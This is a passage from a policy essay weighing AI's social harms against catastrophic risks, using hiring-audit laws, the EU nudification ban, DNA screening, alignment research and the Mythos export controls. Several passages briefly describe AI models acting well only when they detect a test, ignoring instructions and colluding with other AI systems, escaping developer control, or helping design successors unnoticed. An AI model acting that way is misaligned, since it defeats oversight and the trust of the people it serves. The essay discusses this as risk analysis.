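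HSE's limits on individual risk are also a reason not to neglect catastrophe, even though they give no extra weight to large accidents. HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable when others impose it on members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in one is the probability that it happens. The AI experts' estimate of 3% comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is over the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,500 a year, which HSE would tolerate only if companies had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. On either estimate, a regulator that followed these rules would demand precautions. It could still consider inequality the larger problem, because the limits are for deciding what a company must fix, not for ranking problems.

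The Dutch formula becomes useless when extended to extinction. For 8.2 billion deaths, it would permit one such accident in about 7 × 10²² years, some five trillion times the age of the universe. No engineer could show that an AI system met that standard. Physicists faced a milder version of this problem with a particle collider. Some of them argued that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that with six billion people alive, a risk at that upper bound would mean 120 deaths on average, and nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

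The analogy between industrial hazards and AI is weakest in how the risks are estimated. Engineers can use records of broken valves and leaking tanks to estimate how often a plant might explode, but AI catastrophe has no reference class. HSE can act without a reliable estimate because it expects companies to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk. When a hazard is too new for such practice to exist, it looks for other measures. Good practice for automated decisions about benefits or jobs is fairly well known and includes testing for discrimination and giving people a real chance to appeal, but researchers are still working out what it would be for keeping control of AI systems more capable than the people supervising them.

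## Which AI harms policy has managed to reduce

Knowing good practice for automated hiring helps applicants only if employers follow it. Lazar and colleagues argued for putting present harms first partly because "we can mitigate these risks now". That could mean that people know the harms exist, that they have remedies, or that governments can enact the remedies and make people obey them. Only obedience reduces harm:

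share of harm removed = share the remedy would remove if everyone followed it × share of cases in which people follow it

A remedy that would halve a harm, but that only 5% of employers adopt, removes 2.5% of it.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have the software independently audited every year, post the results online and tell candidates about it. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just passes the regulators' four-fifths test.

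Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to applicants. Five months after the law took effect, 155 students checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) and found reports from 18 and notices from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for over a year and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

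Nobody can calculate a rate of lawbreaking from these figures, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Two firms with the same product can therefore disagree about whether they are covered. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published audit that revealed bias could lead to a more expensive discrimination case.

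Of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from employers' published audits, 96% were above 0.8. This could overstate how fair the tools are, because employers with worse results may have withheld them, and many audits lack data on some applicants' race or sex. If a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, its impact ratio is 0.84. But if it also rejected 20 Black applicants who hadn't stated their race, the true ratio is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7, which is below the 0.8 needed to pass.

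City officials did little checking. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32. When the auditors rang the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department.

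Enforcement may now improve. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new data-analysis division. New York can act effectively against a single company with identifiable victims. In September 2026 it won $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

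Local Law 144 is the best-known law against AI bias in hiring, one of the technology's best-documented harms, but it has no measured benefit. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't tell whether the law had reduced discrimination or increased it. Even if every employer complied, it might achieve little, because it sets no limit on how biased a tool can be. It relies on applicants to avoid biased employers, and on that pressure to make vendors improve their products.

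### A European ban and a European delay

The EU's AI Act goes further than New York's law by requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. Those duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for software used in recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and cars. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities.

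The same amendment banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI "nudification", which means making realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment became law. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

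Legislators could act faster on nudification than on AI recruitment tools because they didn't have to decide how much of it was acceptable. Recruitment tools have legitimate uses, so regulators need standards for testing them and employers need time to meet those standards. Almost nobody defends a website that makes fake nude images of strangers, and a victim can show the image and often identify the site that made it.

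Enforcing the EU's ban on AI nudifiers is harder. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that most of the biggest sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the first day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) puts the number at nine of the top ten, and reports that the sites received over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

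A first-day count is weak evidence of what the ban will achieve in a year, but it does show that those clearly responsible can be out of reach. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found live manipulated images of only eight. Much of the material is on small sites, often outside Europe, so the researchers want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility. Those companies have European offices and a lot to lose. The European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of tools for making it.

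Inequality and distrust are harder to regulate because no single company produces them and a law can't simply ban them. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) observes that American legislators have passed few AI laws and that most proposals address particular uses and industries. Those proposals leave out many of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor list.

Governments have remedies for inequality outside AI law, and this is the best evidence for the ranking's defenders. In 2021 the United States temporarily enlarged its child tax credit and sent most households emergency payments. By the Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure, child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after Congress let both policies lapse. A similar policy would help families who lost income because of AI, and officials wouldn't have to prove that AI was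 the cause. But it is hard to get legislators to adopt such policies and keep them. Nobody has shown a remedy for lost trust in the news that works across a whole country.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Defences against catastrophic misuse have a similar problem with compliance. Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and a terrorist might do the same to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. A careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening because it helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

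Members of an industry consortium have voluntarily screened synthetic DNA orders since 2009, but not every supplier does. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

Researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, tested suppliers' screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. But screening software can improve quickly once somebody finds a weakness. Microsoft scientists reported in 2025 that the software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. They worked with its makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

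Partial compliance is worth less in DNA screening than in hiring. Correcting the software at half of all employers would help roughly half of the applicants, but a determined attacker could get around proper screening at half of all DNA suppliers by ordering from the rest. Screening would still stop careless attackers and give the police warnings, but much of its value depends on the last few suppliers. A law that covered them all could therefore do far more good than one would expect from the voluntary system, and the industry it would regulate is small.

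Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have an "underwhelming" record on resilience, which requires legislators to find money and many agencies to cooperate. They say the American federal government does this badly. They concede that restrictions on AI companies are politically easier, since a president can impose them alone, but expect them to work less well. Their preferred defence against misuse therefore depends on the same slow institutions as their remedies for social harms.

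### Progress in alignment training

Researchers are still looking for a dependable remedy for misalignment. The most encouraging recent result is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026), which reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. A model trained instead on cases like those in the test did better on the test but not in separate audits.

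The carry-over matters because nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. But a method that works in one set of experiments may not work generally. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most direct kind of training failed to carry over.

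It is also hard to tell how much risk the training has removed. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. If so, a developer can't cite the low risk of today's models as proof that its methods will control more capable ones.

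Alignment researchers have one advantage over lawmakers who regulate hiring, because a handful of companies build the most capable models and each could adopt a better training method for all of its users at once. New York has to persuade thousands of employers to follow its hiring law. Researchers would first have to develop the method, and a company may still reject it if it is expensive or makes its product less useful.

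### Neglected problems and diminishing returns

An extra researcher or dollar usually achieves more in a field that few people have worked on, because the easiest improvements are still available. As a field grows, each addition tends to achieve less. A common simplification is that every doubling of spending removes the same share of a harm. The next dollar then removes:

r = k / x

where x is what people already spend each year and k measures how well the harm responds to spending. If two harms respond equally well, but one receives $100 million a year and the other $1 billion, the next dollar removes ten times as large a share of the first. If nobody knows how to reduce the first harm, its k might be only a tenth as large, and then the advantage disappears.

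There are no reliable current totals for the people or money devoted to either social harms or catastrophic risks. Stephen McAleese, a researcher who tracks the growth of the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked in it full time, 600 of them on technical problems. That October, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve the public, with democracy and work among their priorities.

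How neglected AI's social harms look relative to alignment depends heavily on what counts as work on them. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, had a budget of $455 million in 2024. Very little of it went to algorithms, but the agency's lawyers can sue an employer whose software discriminates. Tax authorities, trade unions and competition regulators were also working on inequality and concentrated power long before ChatGPT. Social harms look like a crowded field if all of these groups count, but almost as neglected as alignment if only AI specialists do. AI companies also have a commercial reason to fund some alignment work, since customers want systems that follow instructions.

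The formula also fits poorly where small efforts achieve almost nothing. A complaints system doesn't work until somebody routes the calls correctly, and DNA screening becomes much more valuable when the last suppliers join.

### Whether present harms are a test for future ones

Lazar and colleagues doubt that a society that neglects present harms can handle future ones, and New York's experience lends their view some support. If officials can't check 32 published audits properly, they will probably struggle to check a company's claim that its newest model is under control.

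But if governments may handle future dangers badly, they should start preparing for them earlier. New York can correct its hiring law after three bad years, but a government can't correct its mistakes after an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a very capable AI.

Governments have also dealt with new dangers before solving older ones. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although many of their cities still had smog. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. Those conditions explain the success better than any earlier progress on environmental problems.

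A more persuasive version of the argument is that work on present harms builds skills and institutions that work on catastrophic risks will later need. Independent auditors, officials who understand software, and protection for whistleblowers would help with both. But some skills don't transfer. For example, knowing how to calculate an impact ratio does little to help an auditor spot a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

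### The size of the difference in tractability

The record doesn't show that policy has generally worked much better on social harms than on catastrophic ones, or the reverse. People understand biased hiring better than misaligned AI and have better remedies for it, but no one has yet measured a reduction in the harm. DNA screening, which addresses a catastrophic danger, is more developed than any remedy for distrust, a social harm. The differences within each group are at least as large as any difference between the two, and they depend mostly on whether the harm is narrow, whether someone is clearly responsible, and whether the law can reach that person or company.

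A defender of the ranking could therefore justify using a tenfold advantage in tractability (r_s/r_c) in the break-even calculation for a particular programme, such as payments to poor families that a legislature is ready to pass, but not for social harms as a whole. In the earlier example, catastrophe comes first without that advantage on either group's median forecast. People who want to prioritise alignment can't assume a tenfold advantage for alignment work either, because they don't yet know how much risk an extra billion dollars would remove.

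## The harms done by licensing and restricting access to AI

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation policies worsen AI's social harms and, "paradoxically", increase the catastrophic risks they are meant to reduce. These policies include licences to build or distribute powerful AI, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it may be possible to oppose these policies without knowing how likely catastrophe is.

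### How restrictions could backfire

Restrictions can worsen social harms by concentrating power. If only a few companies may build powerful models, they face less competition, and the officials who license them gain a say in what everyone else may research and publish. Narayanan and Kapoor also give four reasons why restrictions could make catastrophe more likely:

- Monoculture would increase, because applications would have fewer models to run on.
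- A country that relied on keeping models out of the wrong hands would have few other defences if somebody leaked one or an adversary trained its own.
- Only the leading companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.
- Developers who don't trust users would let the AI decide what is safe, and might give it more data and autonomy for that purpose. A chatbot might read someone's search history, for example, to judge whether a question was malicious.

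These reasons aren't equally strong. An open model can also create a monoculture if thousands of companies build on it, and its developer can't make them install a fix. A licensing law could require companies to give outside safety researchers access to their models. Companies can let their models judge users' intentions even without a licensing law. The point about leaks is harder to answer, because legislators who believe they have kept a dangerous model out of circulation have less reason to pay for other defences.

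### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson admires the 2025 essay but doubts its conclusions about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agrees that the economy so far looks much as it would if AI were a normal technology. But he writes that cars never turned themselves into "fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas a self-improving AI might rapidly develop terrifying abilities. He thinks treating AI as abnormal compels governments to adopt "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

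Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They name three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect and not harm that has occurred.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a terrorist might misuse.
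3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction. They consider export controls on chips modest, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restrictions gain little time. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but it was partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They see no such bottleneck for AI, and estimate that publicly available abilities trail the most advanced by "at most a few months". To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open models and perhaps even the movement of researchers. Kapoor and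 Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say how far they would go.

Supporters can answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck, since few factories can make them. This bottleneck helps limit who trains the most capable models, but it does much less to limit who runs a released or stolen model.

Even a few months' head start can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new model lets attackers do 100 units of damage in their first month, and defenders who have the model fix 10% of the remaining software flaws each month. If both sides get it at once, the damage eventually totals 1,000 units (100 ÷ 0.1). If defenders get it six months earlier, only 53% of the flaws remain when the attackers start (0.9⁶), and the total falls to about 530. If defenders fix only 2% of the flaws a month, the same head start reduces the damage by just 11%.

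In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer who worries more about hacking and about a few companies' control of AI than about extinction, notes that many power and water companies still run their equipment with an unencrypted communication protocol from 1979. Replacing such equipment takes years, so a delay of a few months would do little for these companies unless the work had already begun. Restriction and resilience therefore partly complement each other, although Kapoor and Narayanan mostly present them as competing approaches.

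### When no probability justifies a remedy

In the break-even calculation, a unit of effort against catastrophe prevents an average loss of p × r_c × C. If a policy makes catastrophe more likely, r_c is negative, which makes the product negative for any p above zero. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% should then oppose the policy more strongly than someone who puts it at 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reject licensing for this reason without giving any probability.

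This is a valid argument against licensing, but it isn't a reason to rank catastrophe lower. A funder who accepted everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about licensing could still put catastrophe first and spend the money on alignment research or DNA screening. A defender of the ranking who relied on this argument alone would have to show that every available remedy for catastrophe fails or backfires. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe that, since they recommend several remedies themselves.

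Rejecting a restriction may also require more knowledge of probabilities than the formula suggests, because one policy can make one kind of catastrophe less likely and another more likely. For example, licensing might remove 20% of the risk of catastrophic misuse but raise the risk of catastrophic misalignment by 5%, because fewer outsiders can study the models.

| Risk from misuse | Risk from misalignment | Change from less misuse | Change from more misalignment | Net change in risk |
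|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | −0.2 points | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| 0.5% | 3% | −0.1 points | +0.15 points | +0.05 points |

With these effects, licensing backfires only if misalignment is more than four times as likely as misuse. Judging whether it does requires comparing the two likelihoods, but not knowing either one. Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment by far the more speculative of the two dangers, which makes it harder for them to argue that licensing does net harm by increasing the risk of misalignment.

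### Encryption and Japan's nuclear shutdown

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the American government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s. Officials feared that criminals and foreign enemies would communicate in secret, so they limited the export of strong encryption software. They also proposed "backdoors" that would let the government read private messages, and investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed most of the limits, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

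The controls, which officials had defended on security grounds, did lasting damage to Americans' security. American companies made weak versions of their software for export, and many web servers still supported the weak codes long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which tricked browsers into using one of these codes. Breaking the code cost about $100 in rented computing. Roughly a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's.

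Encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI because it mainly protects people, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as much as defenders. The encryption programs were also small enough to print on clothing, so controls on them were less likely to work than controls on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 did a different kind of harm. The country burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people in 21 cities heated their homes less and that at least 1,280 more people died as a result from 2011 to 2014. Those cities had 28% of the population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere.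 Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that the government's campaigns to save electricity also increased deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident did. That is a strong warning about the harm precaution can do, but it isn't a full test of the decision. Closing reactors is beneficial if it prevents future accidents, and the deaths from a past accident don't measure that benefit.

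Weak encryption backfired, but the shutdown made another nuclear accident less likely while causing a separate harm. A restriction that causes a separate harm K is worthwhile only when p × r_c × C is larger than K. Suppose a licensing law would remove 1% of the expected loss from catastrophe and do social damage equal to 1 million life-equivalents. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, the law would be worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe exceeded 1.2%. It would therefore be justified at the AI experts' median estimate of 3% for extinction, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. An opponent who objects to licensing because of its social harm still needs an estimate of p.

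### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* reports that it solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete a year earlier. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including about 50 companies in its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix the flaws in their own software first.

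The arrangement gave defenders an uneven head start. According to the commentator T.K. Arun, the first 40 organisations with access were all American except for the UK's AI Security Institute. Pradhan (2026), writing from India in *The Making of a Mythos*, calls this an "asymmetry in access". Indian users benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows, but an Indian power company with old software of its own couldn't use Mythos to check it.

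The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but objects to treating restriction as a lasting solution. It cites an estimate that open models trail the most advanced ones by six to nine months, which would mean an open equivalent of Mythos arrives between October 2026 and January 2027. It also warns that restrictions draw money away from resilience, noting that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the main federal cybersecurity agency for 2027. But the administration had proposed a cut of nearly $500 million the year before, when Mythos did not yet exist, so the cuts are weak evidence that restrictions displaced spending on resilience.

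The government's restriction went much further than Anthropic's. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the model that passed risky requests to a weaker system. Three days later, after Amazon told the White House about a way around these safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Fable or Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic found it too complicated to block only foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone.

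Two weeks later the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime" with secret standards.

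The June order has all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks. Officials acted on a reported weakness, not an attack, and they burdened a developer and its customers. They also used export law in a way that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented. The episode supports the fear of single points of failure as well, because one letter cut off users around the world, including people using Mythos 5 to repair software. The damage was probably small because Fable had been public for only three days. A similar order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year could be dangerous.

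On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This latest restriction is voluntary, so the objection that a state is limiting the company's freedom doesn't apply. But a pause in releases doesn't by itself prevent a developer from using its newest models internally, so it could widen the gap between what the developer and the public can do.

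Restricting access to AI could also leave the danger of misalignment almost unchanged, because a model can act against its developer's intent before anyone outside the company has used it. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments must therefore restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment.

### The case for licensing

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from research institutes, universities and AI companies made the best-known case for regulating the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly through theft or open release. It proposes safety standards, mandatory registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that might include licences. Regulators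 already check aircraft and medicines before they are sold, and few people see this as an attack on freedom.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same comparison in a June 2026 essay. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted governments to require rigorous testing and to block or reverse the release of models that fail. The Commerce Department's order came days later, without the public standards such a system would need. It is therefore better evidence against improvised licensing than against licensing under a law that sets out tests and appeals.

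The AI Futures Project had already replied to the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. The group says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and that hardly anyone in AI safety does. It expects corporate AI to become dangerous first, so it would regulate the leading companies or seek treaties between countries. It argues that this would reduce both concentrated power and misalignment, and might help open models catch up.

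The reply is persuasive because restrictions can either reduce the leading companies' advantage by slowing them down or increase it by stopping others from catching up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mostly rules that slow the leaders, including outside evaluators inside AI companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Even these could favour large companies if smaller ones had to meet the same requirements and couldn't afford the staff.

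The AI Futures Project is also unconvinced that spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. It asks whether a government that had to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find this easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Having fewer suppliers can mean more damage when one fails, but it also makes an attack already under way easier to stop.

### Measured effects on competition

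Neither side has good measurements of how AI rules affect competition. The June order lasted only 18 days, too short to reshape a market. The nearest evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the following week. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

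The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though some of it persisted in advertising. The privacy law was also less restrictive than licensing, since it let any supplier that followed the rules operate, whereas a licensing system shuts out every company without a licence. The study makes it credible that AI licensing would increase concentration, but it doesn't show by how much or for how long.

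### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is far stricter than any licensing proposal. According to the sponsors' summary, it would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

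The bill is precautionary and would restrict developers who have harmed nobody, but it wouldn't bypass the normal process, because Congress would have to pass it. The much milder June order has all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks, so the marks don't measure severity. A more direct objection to the bill is that its definition is too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits that the bill would prohibit.

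Whether a ban would backfire depends mainly on who obeyed it. If every country did, no licensed company would be left with a monopoly, and a major source of misalignment risk would disappear. If only the United States did, development might move to less careful companies or to secret military projects, which is why the sponsors want international agreements. Even a universal ban would do a lot of harm, because people would lose medicines and other benefits the prohibited systems might have produced. As with the hypothetical licensing law, anyone weighing that harm would need to judge how likely catastrophe is.

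### Policies that restrict nobody's access

Some laws address catastrophe without limiting who can use AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. New York adopted a similar law that December. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei considers transparency laws insufficient because a company can publish an alarming assessment and release the model anyway.

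Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency rules among their no-regret policies. The AI Futures Project supports them too, and describes the two authors as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Many resilience measures are also useful whichever dangers one ranks highest. A hospital that patches its software, for example, is safer from ordinary criminals, from terrorists with AI and from an AI that escapes its developer's control.

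However, resilience does not fully address misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI and expect them to have the advantage in many areas. The AI Futures Project objects that this works only if the defenders' AI is trustworthy. If the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, they might ignore their instructions and strike a deal. Patching software and screening DNA orders would still make some attacks harder, but a government that depended on AI to run those defences would also need a way to align it.

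## How the ranking changes with the speed of AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic harm above catastrophe on the condition that AI changes society slowly. This could mean that AI systems gain new abilities slowly or that people are slow to use those abilities. In their 2025 guide, they say the speed of new abilities matters less, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. They add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. This reasoning is much more convincing for some harms than for others.

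### Slow progress and slow adoption

If AI's abilities improve over decades and organisations take years more to use them, many workers in threatened occupations can retire or retrain before their jobs disappear, though inequality still grows if the owners of AI keep most of the gains. Slow progress also gives rivals time to copy the leading company and competition authorities time to act against it. Attackers get new tools gradually, and people use a misaligned system for years in minor jobs where they can notice its faults.

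The ranking is strongest if AI progress is slow, but even then it doesn't necessarily hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in that case. In the earlier example, which assumes 10 million life-equivalents of systemic harm and effort that is equally effective against both risks, a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of humanity ranks first if its probability is above 1.2%. A defender of the ranking must therefore think that the panel's estimate is too high, that social losses are larger than in the example, or that they are easier to prevent than a catastrophe.

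### Fast progress and slow adoption

If AI abilities improve quickly but most organisations adopt them slowly, misuse becomes more dangerous well before the economy changes much. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan forecast slow job losses because they expect slow adoption. But their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

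Slow adoption may even help attackers, because most defenders are organisations. A criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money and test every change to its software. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more because they have deeper access to their own systems. That precedent is much more reassuring for software companies than for schools and power grids, which Kapoor and Narayanan agree are poorly defended. Biological attacks also require materials, equipment and practical skill, so fast progress probably increases the danger of cyberattacks first.

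Slow adoption by outside users offers little protection against misalignment either, because a developer runs its newest models before releasing them. A misaligned model could do damage while its developer was still testing it.

Inequality grows at about the speed of adoption, with the first losses in occupations that adopt AI early, such as programming. Power can become concentrated faster. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a company with a six-month lead has models that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals' models can (2^(6/7)). If it doubles every three and a half months, the same lead means tasks 3.3 times as long. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, doubts that AI's help with research will cause a fast takeoff, but still sees two or three companies becoming an oligopoly.

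In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) expects something like this future. Newport thinks that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but that companies racing towards it will run reckless experiments and cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Someone who agrees can keep misalignment low in the ranking but has to move cyberattacks up.

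### Fast takeoff

A fast takeoff would begin with AI companies automating their own research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described such a future in detail in *AI 2027*. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

Slow adoption of AI by ordinary firms would hardly delay its use in AI research, because a developer needs nobody's permission to use it in its own laboratory. A misaligned system could help design its successor before anyone noticed the misalignment. The risk of misuse would depend partly on security, since a thief who copied the newest model would gain abilities that defenders had not prepared for. Inequality could rise before governments had time to change taxes or benefits, although Narayanan told the machine-learning conference in July 2026 that no milestone in the lab would suddenly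 put everyone out of work.

Faster progress would also increase the risk of concentrated power. A company or government that controlled far better AI than anyone else could gain a decisive advantage before legislators or rivals responded, and AI-enabled coups would become easier. Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore have reason to worry about concentrated power, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a systemic harm, as well as about misalignment.

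### How fast AI is improving

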